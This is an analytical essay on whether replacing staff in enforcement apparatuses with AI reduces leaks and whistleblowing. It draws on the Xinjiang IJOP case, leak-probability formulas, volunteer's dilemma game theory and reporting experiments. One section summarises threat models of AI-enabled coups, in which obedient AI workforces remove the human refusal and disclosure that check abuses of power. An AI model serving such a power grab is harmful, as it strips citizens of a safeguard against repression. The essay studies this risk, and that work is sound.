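# Whether automating enforcement shrinks the pool of potential leakers

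## The argument and the people it concerns

An enforcement apparatus is all the people, contractors and machines that watch a population, decide whom to act against, and act. Examples include a secret police force, an immigration agency and the censorship department of a social media company. Such bodies have always needed large staffs, and occasionally a staff member has told outsiders what the work involves. States and companies are now handing parts of that work to artificial intelligence. Several writers on AI and government argue that this will leave fewer people who could leak, which will weaken an old check on abuse.

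The argument concerns insiders, meaning anyone with authorised access to the apparatus. They include contractors and the staff of vendors, the private companies that build, sell or run surveillance and censorship systems. Many insiders could expose very little, so the pool of potential leakers includes only those who have access to damaging information and understand what it shows.

### An enforcement chain in Xinjiang

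In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities began a campaign of mass detention in late 2016. By 2019, credible estimates put the number of people in political education camps at up to a million, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, a system that pools data on residents and raises alerts about them. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch enlisted a Berlin security company to reverse engineer the phone app that officials use with the platform. The app and official documents make it possible to reconstruct who did which job.

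Cameras, checkpoints and devices that log nearby phones fed data to the IJOP, but from 2014 the authorities also sent 200,000 cadres from government agencies, state enterprises and public institutions to visit and watch families at home and enter their details into an app. The system flagged cases for investigation, and much of it seems to run on simple rules, such as checking whether a car's driver is its registered owner. An officer then received an instruction by phone, reviewed the case and sent back a form. Officials evaluated the people on the resulting lists and decided whom to detain, and police and camp staff carried out the decision. Supervisors audited the work through the same app, which scored each official's performance. The Public Security Bureau managed the system, and subsidiaries of a state-owned military contractor supplied the software.

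In one week of June 2017 the platform produced 24,412 names, according to leaked police bulletins that ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, published in 2019 as part of the China Cables. After what one bulletin called "verification work", officials sent 15,683 of those people to camps and formally arrested 706, together about two thirds of the list. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to the Irish Times' *China Cables* report.

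Verification of that kind protected few of the people on the list, but an officer who approves nearly every name has still seen the names. Whether the system could be exposed depends less on how carefully the reviewers checked than on how many of them there were and what they understood. There were many reviewers, and they worked hard. One official lamented that colleagues' eyes were tired and red from keeping up with the platform's demands. Human Rights Watch doubted that the authorities could sustain so much labour, and presumed that they might later automate some of the collecting.

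### Which jobs AI can take over

By 2025, AI was used in most links of such chains in China, usually alongside people. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), a survey by an Australian think tank, gives examples from nearly every stage. In a 2023 procurement document, Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, sought a platform that would monitor camera feeds, raise an alarm when a crowd gathered, and find and punish offences such as illegal parking without an officer on the street. The town said it aimed to replace the old model of manual monitoring and street patrols, though ASPI could not tell from Chinese sources how this works in practice.

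Later in the enforcement process, Shanghai's 206 System, a case-management platform for police, prosecutors and courts, advises on whether a suspect meets the conditions for arrest and how dangerous the suspect is. A newer model in the city recommends sentences. If it recommends prosecution and the prosecutor would rather drop the case, the prosecutor has to give reasons and file an approval form. This reverses the direction of auditing, because software now checks whether the prosecutor deviates from its recommendation.

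Clerical work is shrinking too. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) reports that the high court of Hainan province, after adopting a drafting system, spent 70% less time on written judgments and 90% less on procedural documents. A court that drafts faster may employ fewer clerks, or it may hear more cases. Tech Policy Press' *How to Apply the Tyrant Test to Technology* reports that the US immigration enforcement agency ICE has added 24 AI applications. They include tools that process tips, go through social media and phone data, and confirm identities, which are reviewing jobs in which a person reads the file.

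Three kinds of work have proved harder to automate. The first is physical action. When Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, police officers still had to arrest him, which they did within 17 minutes. The second is interpreting meaning. AI now does much of China's online censorship and deletes banned posts within seconds, but ASPI found that platforms still rely on human reviewers "for now" for satire, coded speech and minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. The third is maintenance. iFlyTek developed the 206 System, and one of its subsidiaries was still maintaining it in August 2025.

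### Leaks, whistleblowing, refusals and breaches

A leak is an insider's unauthorised disclosure of information to the press, researchers or the public. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of believed wrongdoing, whether through official channels or outside them. An official who passes a rival's file to a newspaper out of spite is only leaking, and an auditor who reports an illegal programme to the proper inspector is only whistleblowing. A disclosure can also be both, as the Xinjiang Papers plausibly were. Ramzy and Buckley's *‘Absolutely No Mercy’* (2019), published in the New York Times, described more than 400 pages of internal documents on the detentions in Xinjiang. The China Project's *Rare leaked documents detail China’s abuse of Muslims in Xinjiang* (2019) quotes the newspaper's account of the source as a member of the Chinese political establishment who requested anonymity and hoped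 the disclosure would keep party leaders from escaping blame for the detentions.

Refusing an order is different from leaking. Wang Yongzhi, who appears in those papers, ran Yarkand County and released more than 7,000 detainees on his own initiative. According to a confession quoted in an AFP report that NDTV carried, he feared that rounding up so many people would "knowingly fan conflict and deepen resentment". His superiors stripped him of power and circulated the confession, which may well have been coerced, to officials across the region. Outsiders learned of his refusal only because somebody else leaked the file.

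In a breach, data is taken or exposed without any insider deciding to release it, because an intruder gets in or someone leaves a database open by mistake. Outsiders sometimes cannot tell a breach from a leak. In February 2024, someone posted 190 megabytes of files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked targets for the state, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tsui (2024), in *Massive leak spotlights China's use of private hackers*, reported that there was no indication of who had posted the files.

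Automation threatens refusal most directly, because only people who make or carry out decisions can refuse, and automation replaces those people with machines. Leaking does not depend on holding any particular job. A system administrator, for example, cannot release a prisoner but may be able to copy every prisoner's file. Whistleblowing through official channels requires both a willing person and an office that will act on the complaint, so automation makes little difference where no such office exists. Breaches do not require an insider's decision, and a state that automates may well suffer more of them because it will store more data on more machines.

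### The argument and its two main versions

The argument runs as follows.

1. Repression on a large scale needs many people to carry it out.
2. Some of those people will expose what they see.
3. AI systems can take over their jobs.
4. So, as states automate, exposure becomes rarer.

The first premise has wide support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence over their own institutions as AI replaces them, points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that those people can question or refuse orders. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also stated that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed the cooperation of many people. In *AI and Civil Service Purges*, an essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that the size and continuity of the civil service slow any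 change a leader orders. They argue that with AI in those posts, a leader could redirect an immigration agency towards new targets with a single instruction. Their worry is more about obedience than secrecy, but it also rests on the fact that governments have needed many people to carry out orders.

*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, offers cases from democracies in support of the second premise. Members of parliament learned of secret risk-scoring systems, such as the Dutch welfare-fraud model SyRI, only after leaks. The paper concludes that the harms of such systems stay invisible until a whistleblower or a litigant forces disclosure. The cases show that leaks can reveal what formal oversight missed, but not how often this happens, because secret systems that nobody exposed could not be included. By the paper's own account, litigants can also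 force disclosure, so it does not depend only on insiders.

In *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, Matthew Tokson (2025), a law professor at the University of Utah, combines the third premise with the conclusion. He argues that a largely automated police force needs far fewer people than a traditional one, leaving a commander fewer people to win over, and that machines will do as ordered. He contrasts this with the night in 2024 when South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The soldiers did not fire on the staffers and legislators who blocked their way, and one who had pointed his rifle at a party spokeswoman backed off when she asked whether he was ashamed. Tokson adds that human employees of an autocratic regime can document its abuses, and that full automation "can eliminate the possibility of whistleblowing".

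For full automation, the claim about whistleblowing is close to true by definition, because nobody would be taking part who could report anything. But no existing apparatus is close to fully automated, and Tokson's article gives no estimate of the effect of partial automation. His South Korean example concerns refusal, so it doesn't directly support the claim about whistleblowing. As staff numbers fall, whistleblowing may change differently from refusal.

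The other main version comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The report argues that building a military force today takes many people a long time, so someone would notice a private army and stop it, whereas an AI workforce could develop autonomous weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". It adds that government employees can use discretion in carrying out an order, refuse it, or report it. A head of state who replaced them with loyal AI systems would remove all of these checks at once, which would be especially serious in a body such as an electoral commission. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson again raised the point about refusal and said that leaders who rely on many helpers have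 to offer them a justification, while AI replacements would follow instructions with far fewer qualms.

Forethought states that its scenarios assume AI well beyond the systems of its day. These future systems would surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and could do physical work by controlling robots. Forethought does not treat blind loyalty as inevitable. It recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law, and that AI companies log how their own staff use the systems and review the logs for signs of misuse.

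The two versions also differ in how soon a leak must come to be useful. A coup is a single event, so a disclosure isn't of much use unless it comes beforehand. Documentation of abuse keeps its value for years. The China Cables date from 2017 and reached the public in 2019, when the camps had already held hundreds of thousands of people. That was far too late for a warning, but the documents were still extremely valuable as evidence. So if having fewer leaks merely delayed exposure, it could matter a great deal for Forethought's argument and rather less for Tokson's.

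### Objections, and what the evidence can measure

There are three main objections to the claim that fewer staff means less exposure. Technical staff remain, and an engineer or administrator may see far more than the clerks the system replaced. Data stores grow, so a single leak or breach can expose more than it once did. And the AI systems may disclose information themselves, by reporting an order to someone outside or by leaving records that others can read.

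The expected number of leaks in a year is the number of potential leakers multiplied by the per-person leak rate. That rate is the chance that one insider leaks in one year. If an agency cuts its pool of potential leakers from 1,000 people to 100 and the rate stays the same, it should expect a tenth as many leaks. The US National Security Agency reasoned along these lines when, after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, it planned to replace most of its system administrators with machines.

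The share of people who leak could also change. It could fall, because managers who need only 100 people can choose the most loyal and watch them more closely, and each of the 100 will know that investigators have fewer suspects. It could rise if those who remain see more of the whole operation and like it less.

The expected volume of leaked material also depends on how much each insider can take. If each of the 100 can copy ten times as much as each of the 1,000 could, the expected volume stays the same but arrives in fewer, larger batches. Volume is a poor guide to value, though. The four IJOP bulletins that ICIJ published came to 11 pages. They existed because the people running the campaign had to explain the platform to police and local party officials across the region. An apparatus with fewer people to instruct would probably produce fewer such documents. It would instead produce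 configuration files, prompts and logs, which may be just as damning but take more skill to find and interpret.

The remaining quantity is how much can be disclosed by other means, through breaches, lawsuits, procurement notices, the records of AI companies, and the AI systems themselves. Human Rights Watch learned what the IJOP looks for largely by reading the app's code, and ASPI worked from state media and procurement documents that anyone could in principle have found. Such sources reduce the dependence on insiders but don't always end it. Before publishing, Human Rights Watch still showed screenshots from the app to a person familiar with it, who recognised it.

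## Formal models: how the number of insiders affects the chance of a leak

If a single leak would expose the secret, the chance that at least one person leaks within a given time matters more than the expected number of leaks. David Robert Grimes derived a formula for that chance in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test claims such as a faked moon landing, which would have required many people to stay silent, but the formula applies equally to an enforcement apparatus with something to hide. It assumes that insiders act independently, and under that assumption a secret is always safer with fewer of them. In a game-theoretic model where insiders take account of one another, however, a smaller group can be more likely to leak.

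### Grimes's formula

Let N be the number of insiders who know the secret and t the number of years they have to keep it. Let p be the chance that a given insider gives it away in a year. This is the per-person leak rate, except that Grimes also counts accidents, such as releasing the wrong file.

Each insider keeps the secret for a year with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all N of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one gives it away in a given year, which Grimes calls φ, is the remainder:

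φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

To get from one year to many, Grimes treats exposure as a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that happen at random but at a steady average rate, and uses φ as the rate. The chance of getting through t years without such an event is e^(−φt), where e is about 2.718. So the chance L that the secret has come out by then is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

When N × p is small, φ is almost equal to it, and L depends almost entirely on p and the total number of person-years. A hundred people keeping a secret for ten years run about the same risk as a thousand keeping it for one. Grimes's later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same model and describes the process as memoryless, meaning that someone who has kept quiet for nine years is as likely to talk in the tenth as in the first.

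The difficult part is finding p. Grimes worked backwards from three American secrets that came out:

- The National Security Agency's PRISM programme collected internet users' data for about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis for 25 years, until Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, went to the press in 1972.
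- FBI examiners gave misleading forensic evidence in criminal trials. Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist there, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors from 1992 and exposed the practice in 1998.

Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of exposure had reached at least one half. Setting L to 0.5 and solving for p gives a lower bound:

p > 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

For N, Grimes used the largest plausible headcount, which gives the lowest estimate of p and so makes secrets look easier to keep. Counting all 30,000 NSA staff gives a p of 4.1 in a million per year. The Tuskegee figure, based on 6,700 officers of the health service, is similar, at 4.2 in a million. The FBI case, with 500 forensic staff, gives 2.45 in 10,000, about sixty times the NSA figure. He used the lowest of the three to test conspiracy theories.

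The table applies his formula to both ends of that range, rounded, over ten years.

| Insiders | Chance of a leak if p is 4 in a million | Chance of a leak if p is 2.5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 22% |

The middle column shows the argument about automation in its simplest form. If an agency needed only 100 insiders for work that once took 10,000, its risk of a leak over a decade would fall from about one in three to one in 250. Grimes also calculated how many people can share a secret before the chance of exposure passes 5%. The limit is 1,257 people for ten years and 251 for fifty. At the FBI rate, the ten-year limit would be 21.

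### How far the leak rate can be trusted

An agency with 100 insiders at the higher rate is more likely to suffer a leak than one with 1,000 at the lower rate, so staff size alone doesn't show whether an agency's secrets are safe. Cutting staff lowers the risk at either rate, as long as the rate stays the same. But the three cases suggest that rates can differ between organisations by far more than a factor of ten, and automation may change an agency enough to change its rate.

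Three cases are very few for estimating a rate. In the discussion below nmrqip (2016), *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a post on the journal's website, the paper's editor argued that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest. The economist Richard Tol replied that three were too few to support any conclusion. Each estimate is also imprecise. Even if the headcount were exactly right and leaks followed a Poisson process, one exposure after six years would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with anything from one leak about every 240 years to one every 20 months.

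However, the headcounts are wrong. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had counted the whole NSA workforce, including janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew of PRISM. He also found the resulting leak rate implausibly low. If 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a rate of 4.1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times Grimes's figure and higher than the FBI's.

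The rate of 4 in a million is per employee, and most employees could not have exposed anything. Multiplying it by the number of potential leakers, all of whom could, therefore underestimates the risk. For the same reason, automating the jobs of thousands of clerks who each saw one harmless field of a form may leave the risk almost unchanged.

Another bias works in the opposite direction, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count those that did not. This is the first objection in Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), and Grimes had already conceded that it might raise his estimates. Grimes thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. That may well be true, but no one can check it without a list of the secrets that have not come out.

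Hagen also rejects the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the phone company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information, but little changed. According to Hagen, Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he brought proof. Buxtun, too, tried several times before anyone took up the Tuskegee story, and a group of Black professionals sent an editorial about the study to two national newspapers without success. Grimes's L is therefore at best the chance that somebody talks. The chance that the public learns of the abuse and believes it is lower, and depends on what evidence the person can bring out as well as on the number of insiders.

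### Staff who leave still know

The post that started the exchange between Tol and the editor pointed out a mistake in Grimes's mathematics. His original formula works only if N stays constant, but he had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die. His graphs for those groups showed the chance that the secret had already come out rising for some years and then falling. nmrqip compared this fall to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes accepted the point in *Correction* (2016). The corrected formula replaces φt with the sum of φ over all the years, so it still counts the risk from earlier years after the group shrinks. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

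The correction matters for automation because automation reduces the number of insiders over time. If an agency employs 10,000 insiders for five years and 1,000 for the next five, and p is 4 in a million, the original formula uses only the final headcount and gives a 4% chance of a leak over the decade. The corrected formula gives 19%, nearly all of it from the first five years.

Even the 19% figure depends on the assumption that people who leave stop being a risk. Robbins asked why the dead should be ruled out as sources, given how often lost papers turn up in attics. A clerk replaced by software still remembers what the work involved and may well resent the agency. Dismissing staff therefore does little to shrink the group who could reveal abuses that predate automation, though it does cut off their access to new documents. The full reduction applies only to what the agency does afterwards.

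Grimes also suspected that removing people quickly would unsettle those who remained. He was thinking of deaths and purges, not redundancies, and had no data on either. In one version of his model, p rises in inverse proportion to N, so N × p stays constant and the agency gains almost nothing from having fewer insiders.

### When each insider waits for another

Independence is a reasonable assumption for accidents, but less so for a decision that could put someone in prison, especially if they know that colleagues have seen the same thing. Each may want the abuse to come out but prefer that someone else take the risk. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this kind of situation as a game.

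N insiders know of an abuse. If at least one reports it, each gains a benefit b, which for a person acting out of conscience measures how much they want the abuse to stop. Anyone who reports also suffers a loss c, such as a lost career or a prison sentence. The loss is smaller than the benefit, so a lone insider would report. They all decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

The usual solution is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which everyone reports with the same probability and nobody could do better by changing their own choice while the others keep to theirs.

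Let q be the probability that an insider stays silent. Reporting is worth b − c for certain. Staying silent is worth b if any of the other N − 1 people reports and nothing if none does, which comes to b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If one option were worth more than the other, everyone would choose it and nobody would be mixing. So the two must be equal:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = c/b, which makes q equal to (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). All N people stay silent with probability q^N, so the chance that someone reports is

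1 − (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

Suppose the cost of reporting is half the benefit. With two insiders, each reports with probability 50%, and the chance that at least one reports is 75%. With ten, each reports with probability 7%, and the chance of at least one report is 54%. With a hundred, those figures are 0.7% and just over 50%. Goeree, Holt and Smith, in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, note the odd result that the chance of nobody acting keeps rising as the group grows.

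This follows from the equation for q. Whatever the size of the group, the chance that all of a person's colleagues stay silent has to equal c/b, because only then is that person undecided. Each additional insider therefore makes the others slightly less likely to report, by just enough to keep that chance at c/b. Group size then affects the overall chance of a leak only through the person's own chance of reporting, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

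In this model, a regime that cuts its staff makes a leak more likely, the reverse of Grimes's result. But going from 1,000 insiders to 100 raises the chance by only about a third of a percentage point. Unless the pool falls to a handful of people, its size should hardly matter in practice, while the ratio of cost to benefit should matter a great deal. With ten insiders, the chance of a report is 92% if the cost is a tenth of the benefit and 11% if it is nine tenths. If the cost exceeds the benefit, nobody reports, however many insiders there are.

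### What changes when insiders differ

Of the formula's several assumptions, the one that most obviously fails is that everyone is alike. Diekmann found that when costs are unequal, the chance of a report need not fall as the group grows. He also found that, in the mixed equilibrium, the people with the lowest costs or the strongest interest in disclosure are the most likely to stay silent. He thought real people would hardly behave like that, which is a good reason to doubt the mixed equilibrium when people differ. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer’s dilemma*, let costs vary from person to person and found that the chance of success could rise over some ranges of group size and fall over others.

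Some people would also rather act themselves than leave it to others. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, argue that a sizeable minority of such people can save large groups from the dilemma. If each insider has a small, independent chance of being such a person, the chance of finding at least one rises with the number of insiders, and so does the chance of a leak, as in Grimes's model. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that laboratory groups, too, typically do not show the predicted drop in the chance that somebody acts.

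In a harsh regime this may be the usual situation. Most people who work for a secret police force presumably judge that leaking would hurt them far more than it would benefit them, and never seriously consider it. Leaks then depend on the rare employee with an unusual conscience, a grudge or little to lose, and a force of 10,000 is more likely than a force of 100 to have hired one.

A second assumption is that one report is enough, which Klein's experience gives reason to doubt. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study the case where several people must come forward. Even in the best symmetric equilibrium, the chance of success falls as the group grows. If two reports are needed and the cost of reporting is a fifth of the benefit, their equations give a 91% chance of success with four insiders and 79% with ten. Another equilibrium,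 in which nobody reports, always exists because no one gains by being the only witness.

However, people who come forward together may protect one another. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden on each person falls steeply as more people act, for example because an employer finds it harder to retaliate against many people than against one. If that burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group is more likely to act, so cutting staff again helps the regime.

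Colleagues may also decline to support a report they know to be true. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models complaints in Britain's National Health Service as a game between a whistleblower, their colleagues and managers. The managers cannot tell directly whether a complaint is genuine, so they look at how many colleagues back it. But colleagues who give evidence invite scrutiny of their own conduct, and they have more to fear from it when the wrongdoing is more widespread. In the model, protecting whistleblowers' jobs can increase the number of complaints without increasing the share that managers uphold.

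The same fear should be stronger in an enforcement apparatus, where confirming a report of unlawful detentions may mean admitting to a part in them. A smaller staff also has fewer people who could confirm a report. This affects testimony more than documents, because outsiders can sometimes authenticate a document without asking the people who worked with it.

### Fewer suspects

In both models so far, the number of insiders does not affect how much a person risks by leaking. In practice, an anonymous leaker hides among everyone else who could have leaked the same information. The smaller this group, called the anonymity set, the easier it is to find the source.

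*When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a paper on deterring groups from selling confidential data, expresses the expected penalty as the fine multiplied by the chance of tracing the leak to its source. If investigators have no clues and can only pick one of N suspects at random, the leaker's chance of punishment is 1/N. Cutting the staff from 1,000 to 100 would then make the expected penalty ten times larger.

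Putting this cost into the volunteer's dilemma completely changes its prediction. Suppose the punishment is fifty times as bad as the disclosure is good, and every insider is a suspect. With 1,000 insiders, the expected cost of reporting is a twentieth of the benefit, and the chance of a report is 95%. With 100, the expected cost is half the benefit, and the chance is 50%. With 50 or fewer, the expected cost is at least as large as the benefit, and nobody reports. These numbers are invented, but under any heavy punishment, leaks would similarly become rarer as the staff shrinks and stop below a certain size.

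Taking fewer documents can lower a leaker's risk, but only to a point. Jakobsen (2014), in *Information Theoretical Cryptogenography*, proved for a general class of communication that the extra suspicion a person is willing to accept limits how much information they can leak.

The anonymity set for a particular document can be much smaller than the whole staff. If only ten of 1,000 employees opened a file, dismissing the other 990 doesn't make its leaker any easier to identify. A small anonymity set also doesn't deter someone who plans to go public under their own name or has already left the country. It mainly deters insiders who hope to keep their jobs and who could otherwise have gone on leaking for years.

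### Choosing who stays

A ruler who needs fewer people can also choose them more carefully. Choosing carefully changes p rather than N, and simple arithmetic shows how much that could matter.

Suppose 1,000 insiders have an average leak rate of 4 in a million a year, which is Grimes's figure, with 900 loyal people at 1 in a million and 100 disaffected people at 31 in a million. Over ten years, the chance of a leak is 4%. If the agency keeps 100 people picked at random, the chance falls tenfold, to 0.4%. If it can tell the two groups apart perfectly and keeps 100 loyal people, the chance falls fortyfold, to 0.1%.

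However, an agency can rarely choose freely whom to keep, because it needs people who can run the systems. If those happen to be the 100 disaffected people, the chance of a leak is still 3%, and dismissing nine tenths of the staff has achieved very little. Loyalty is also hard to judge in advance, since people who plan to leak have good reason to appear loyal.

Rulers may often have to trade loyalty against competence, because the most loyal candidates are not always the most able. A ruler who has thousands of posts to fill and insists on both qualities will soon run out of candidates. A ruler with only a hundred posts may be able to find people who have both, or to pay appointees so well that they have a lot to lose. AI could ease the trade-off further if software does the skilled work and the humans need only be trustworthy. How much it helps depends on how much specialist work remains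 after automation.

### Where each model applies

Grimes's formula suits a large, long-lived apparatus in which many people come across different pieces of damaging information and any of them might talk for their own reasons. One example is the detention campaign in Xinjiang, which involved 200,000 visiting cadres as well as the police and camp staff. A large cut in numbers there should reduce leaks, provided that it removes people who understood what they saw and that those who remain are no more likely to leak.

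The volunteer's dilemma fits a small team that shares a secret, where everyone knows that the others know it and each would accept the consequences of disclosing it if nobody else were going to. A handful of engineers ordered to turn a surveillance system on opposition politicians might be in that position. The model would not fit if strict compartments kept them from learning what their colleagues knew, because none of them could then count on someone else to disclose the secret. It would also not fit if they had time to confer, because they could then agree on who should act.

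The anonymity effect applies wherever the source hopes to stay hidden and the authorities will investigate. It is strongest in small teams, where the volunteer's dilemma predicts more leaks. If only one person remains, they can't leave the leak to a colleague, which in Diekmann's game makes a report certain. But that person is also the only suspect, so they face the whole penalty and will speak only if they think disclosure is worth it.

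## Experiments and surveys on when people report wrongdoing

Grimes's formula and the volunteer's dilemma imply different answers to whether a smaller group keeps a secret better. Researchers have tested the volunteer's dilemma by putting people into groups of different sizes and paying them according to their choices. Surveys of civil servants provide a rough check on the leak rate.

### Group size in the laboratory

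Franzen (1995), in *Group Size and One-Shot Collective Action*, examined how group size affects cooperation in games played only once. For the volunteer's dilemma, 203 people filled in questionnaires that gave them between one and 100 fellow players. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), who later ran a larger test in Amsterdam and Valencia, reports in *Yes, I'll do it* that the share of Franzen's participants who volunteered did not fall steadily with group size and was higher than the equilibrium predicts.

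In that test, 648 people each made one decision. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and nothing if nobody did. Each volunteer paid €5 or €8, depending on the group. Participants knew their group's size. The table compares the formula's equilibrium prediction with the share who volunteered.

| Group size | Cost €5: predicted | Cost €5: observed | Cost €8: predicted | Cost €8: observed |
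|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 11% | 20% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.6% | 23% |
| about 100 | 0.7% | 21% | 0.2% | 18% |

The prediction held only for groups of three at the lower cost. The predicted chance that anyone in the largest groups would volunteer was 50% at the lower cost and 20% at the higher, but about 22 people volunteered in one of those groups and 17 in the other, when one would have been enough. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of three at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. This was partly luck, since Kopányi-Peuker had only one group of each of the two largest sizes at each cost. If 11% of people volunteer, a group of 15 would have no volunteers about one time in six.

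Goeree and colleagues had people play for 20 rounds in groups of two to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, rounds in which nobody volunteered became rarer. The researchers could explain this by adding some noise to the equilibrium, so that people usually but not always choose the option that pays better. In a large group, someone is then likely to volunteer even when it doesn't pay. Participants also differed widely in how readily they volunteered, which fits the idea that leaks depend on a few unusual employees.

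In the laboratory, a smaller group is more likely to stay silent, as Grimes's model implies. The size of the difference depends on how common volunteers are. If one person in five is willing, groups of 100 and of 30 are both almost certain to include a volunteer, and a group of ten lacks one about one time in nine. If one person in 10,000 is willing, the chance that groups of these sizes include a volunteer falls roughly in proportion to their size.

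People also often delay volunteering. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which any member of a three-person group could volunteer within two minutes. Someone volunteered in about 84% of the groups, but in roughly two thirds of those, no one did so until the last moments. Insiders who know of a planned coup may not know when their last chance to report it will be.

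### When reporting harms someone

Volunteering in these games hurts only the volunteer, whereas a whistleblower exposes another person, often a colleague or a boss, and may feel disloyal. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) built a game closer to whistleblowing in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*. One player proposes how to share a pot of money among several others, who can reject the offer. Only the proposer and one or two of the recipients know how large the pot is, and these insiders can pay to reveal it. An insider who reveals a large pot can only be acting altruistically.

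When disclosure depended on a single insider, close to 60% spoke up. When a second insider could also reveal a large pot, the share fell to 20%. If two people each speak up with a probability of 20%, independently of each other, the chance that at least one does is 36%, so here the secret was more likely to come out with one insider than with two, as in Diekmann's model. This pattern may not hold beyond very small groups. If the rate stayed at 20%, a group of five insiders would be more likely to reveal the secret than a lone insider.

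The second insider made no such difference when the pot was small. Insiders could then gain money by disclosing the pot's size, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that only looked mean. A leaker with a personal stake, such as an officer who hopes to trade documents for asylum, may likewise act without waiting for colleagues.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied how money and public opinion affect the decision to report wrongdoing. They recruited 471 participants at a Californian university. Some formed firms of a manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build loyalty. Others played members of the public. A manager could double the firm's shared fund by breaking the law, which also benefited the employees but cost each of six members of the public $1. Employees said in advance whether they would report a manager who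 broke the law. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. The experimenters then carried out the choice of one employee picked at random, so neither employee could rely on the other to report.

About a third of employees chose to report. Without a reward, 9% to 23% did, depending on the conditions. With a $5 reward, which more than covered the cost of reporting, 40% to 59% did in three of the four conditions and 21% in the other. The results without a reward are more relevant to leakers, who seldom receive one. Even there, it's striking that so many people would pay to punish a manager whose crime had made them money.

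The effect of public opinion depended on what the public knew. In some sessions, members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. This lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points when the public did not know that the crime had cost it money, and raised it by about as much when it did. Butler and colleagues suggest that a similar difference may help explain why many Americans regard Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, as a hero while opinion on Snowden is divided. The harm that Snowden revealed was more diffuse and harder to measure. People under covert surveillance are often like the uninformed public, at least until they learn from a leak what was done to them.

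Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that insiders whom the misconduct had harmed were more likely to report it than those who profited or were unaffected. An agency that watches an ethnic minority may therefore face a greater risk of leaks from employees who belong to that minority, and replacing them with software would remove some of its most likely leakers. In the same experiment, even a simple command to report made people more likely to do so.

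Most of this evidence comes from laboratories, but Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on colleagues' attendance. When employees knew that absentees might be penalized, 15% of those offered no money reported absences. Offering money lowered that share, apparently because people disliked being paid to harm their peers. Money mostly increased reporting in the Californian experiment, where the person exposed was a stranger in the role of a manager.

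### What US civil servants report

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, has surveyed them about wrongdoing since the 1980s. Its report *Blowing The Whistle* (2011) gives the results of a 2010 survey with more than 40,000 respondents. In the previous year, 11.1% had personally observed or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. Of those, 35% did not report it. A third told their immediate supervisor and a fifth told a more senior one. About 5% went to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, and 0.6% told the news media.

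The last figure allows a rough estimate of the leak rate without relying on famous scandals. If 0.6% of the 11.1% told a journalist, about seven in every 10,000 employees did so in a year. That is over 150 times the rate Grimes derived from the NSA case and nearly three times his rate from the FBI case. Unlike Grimes's method, this estimate includes people whose stories never appeared.

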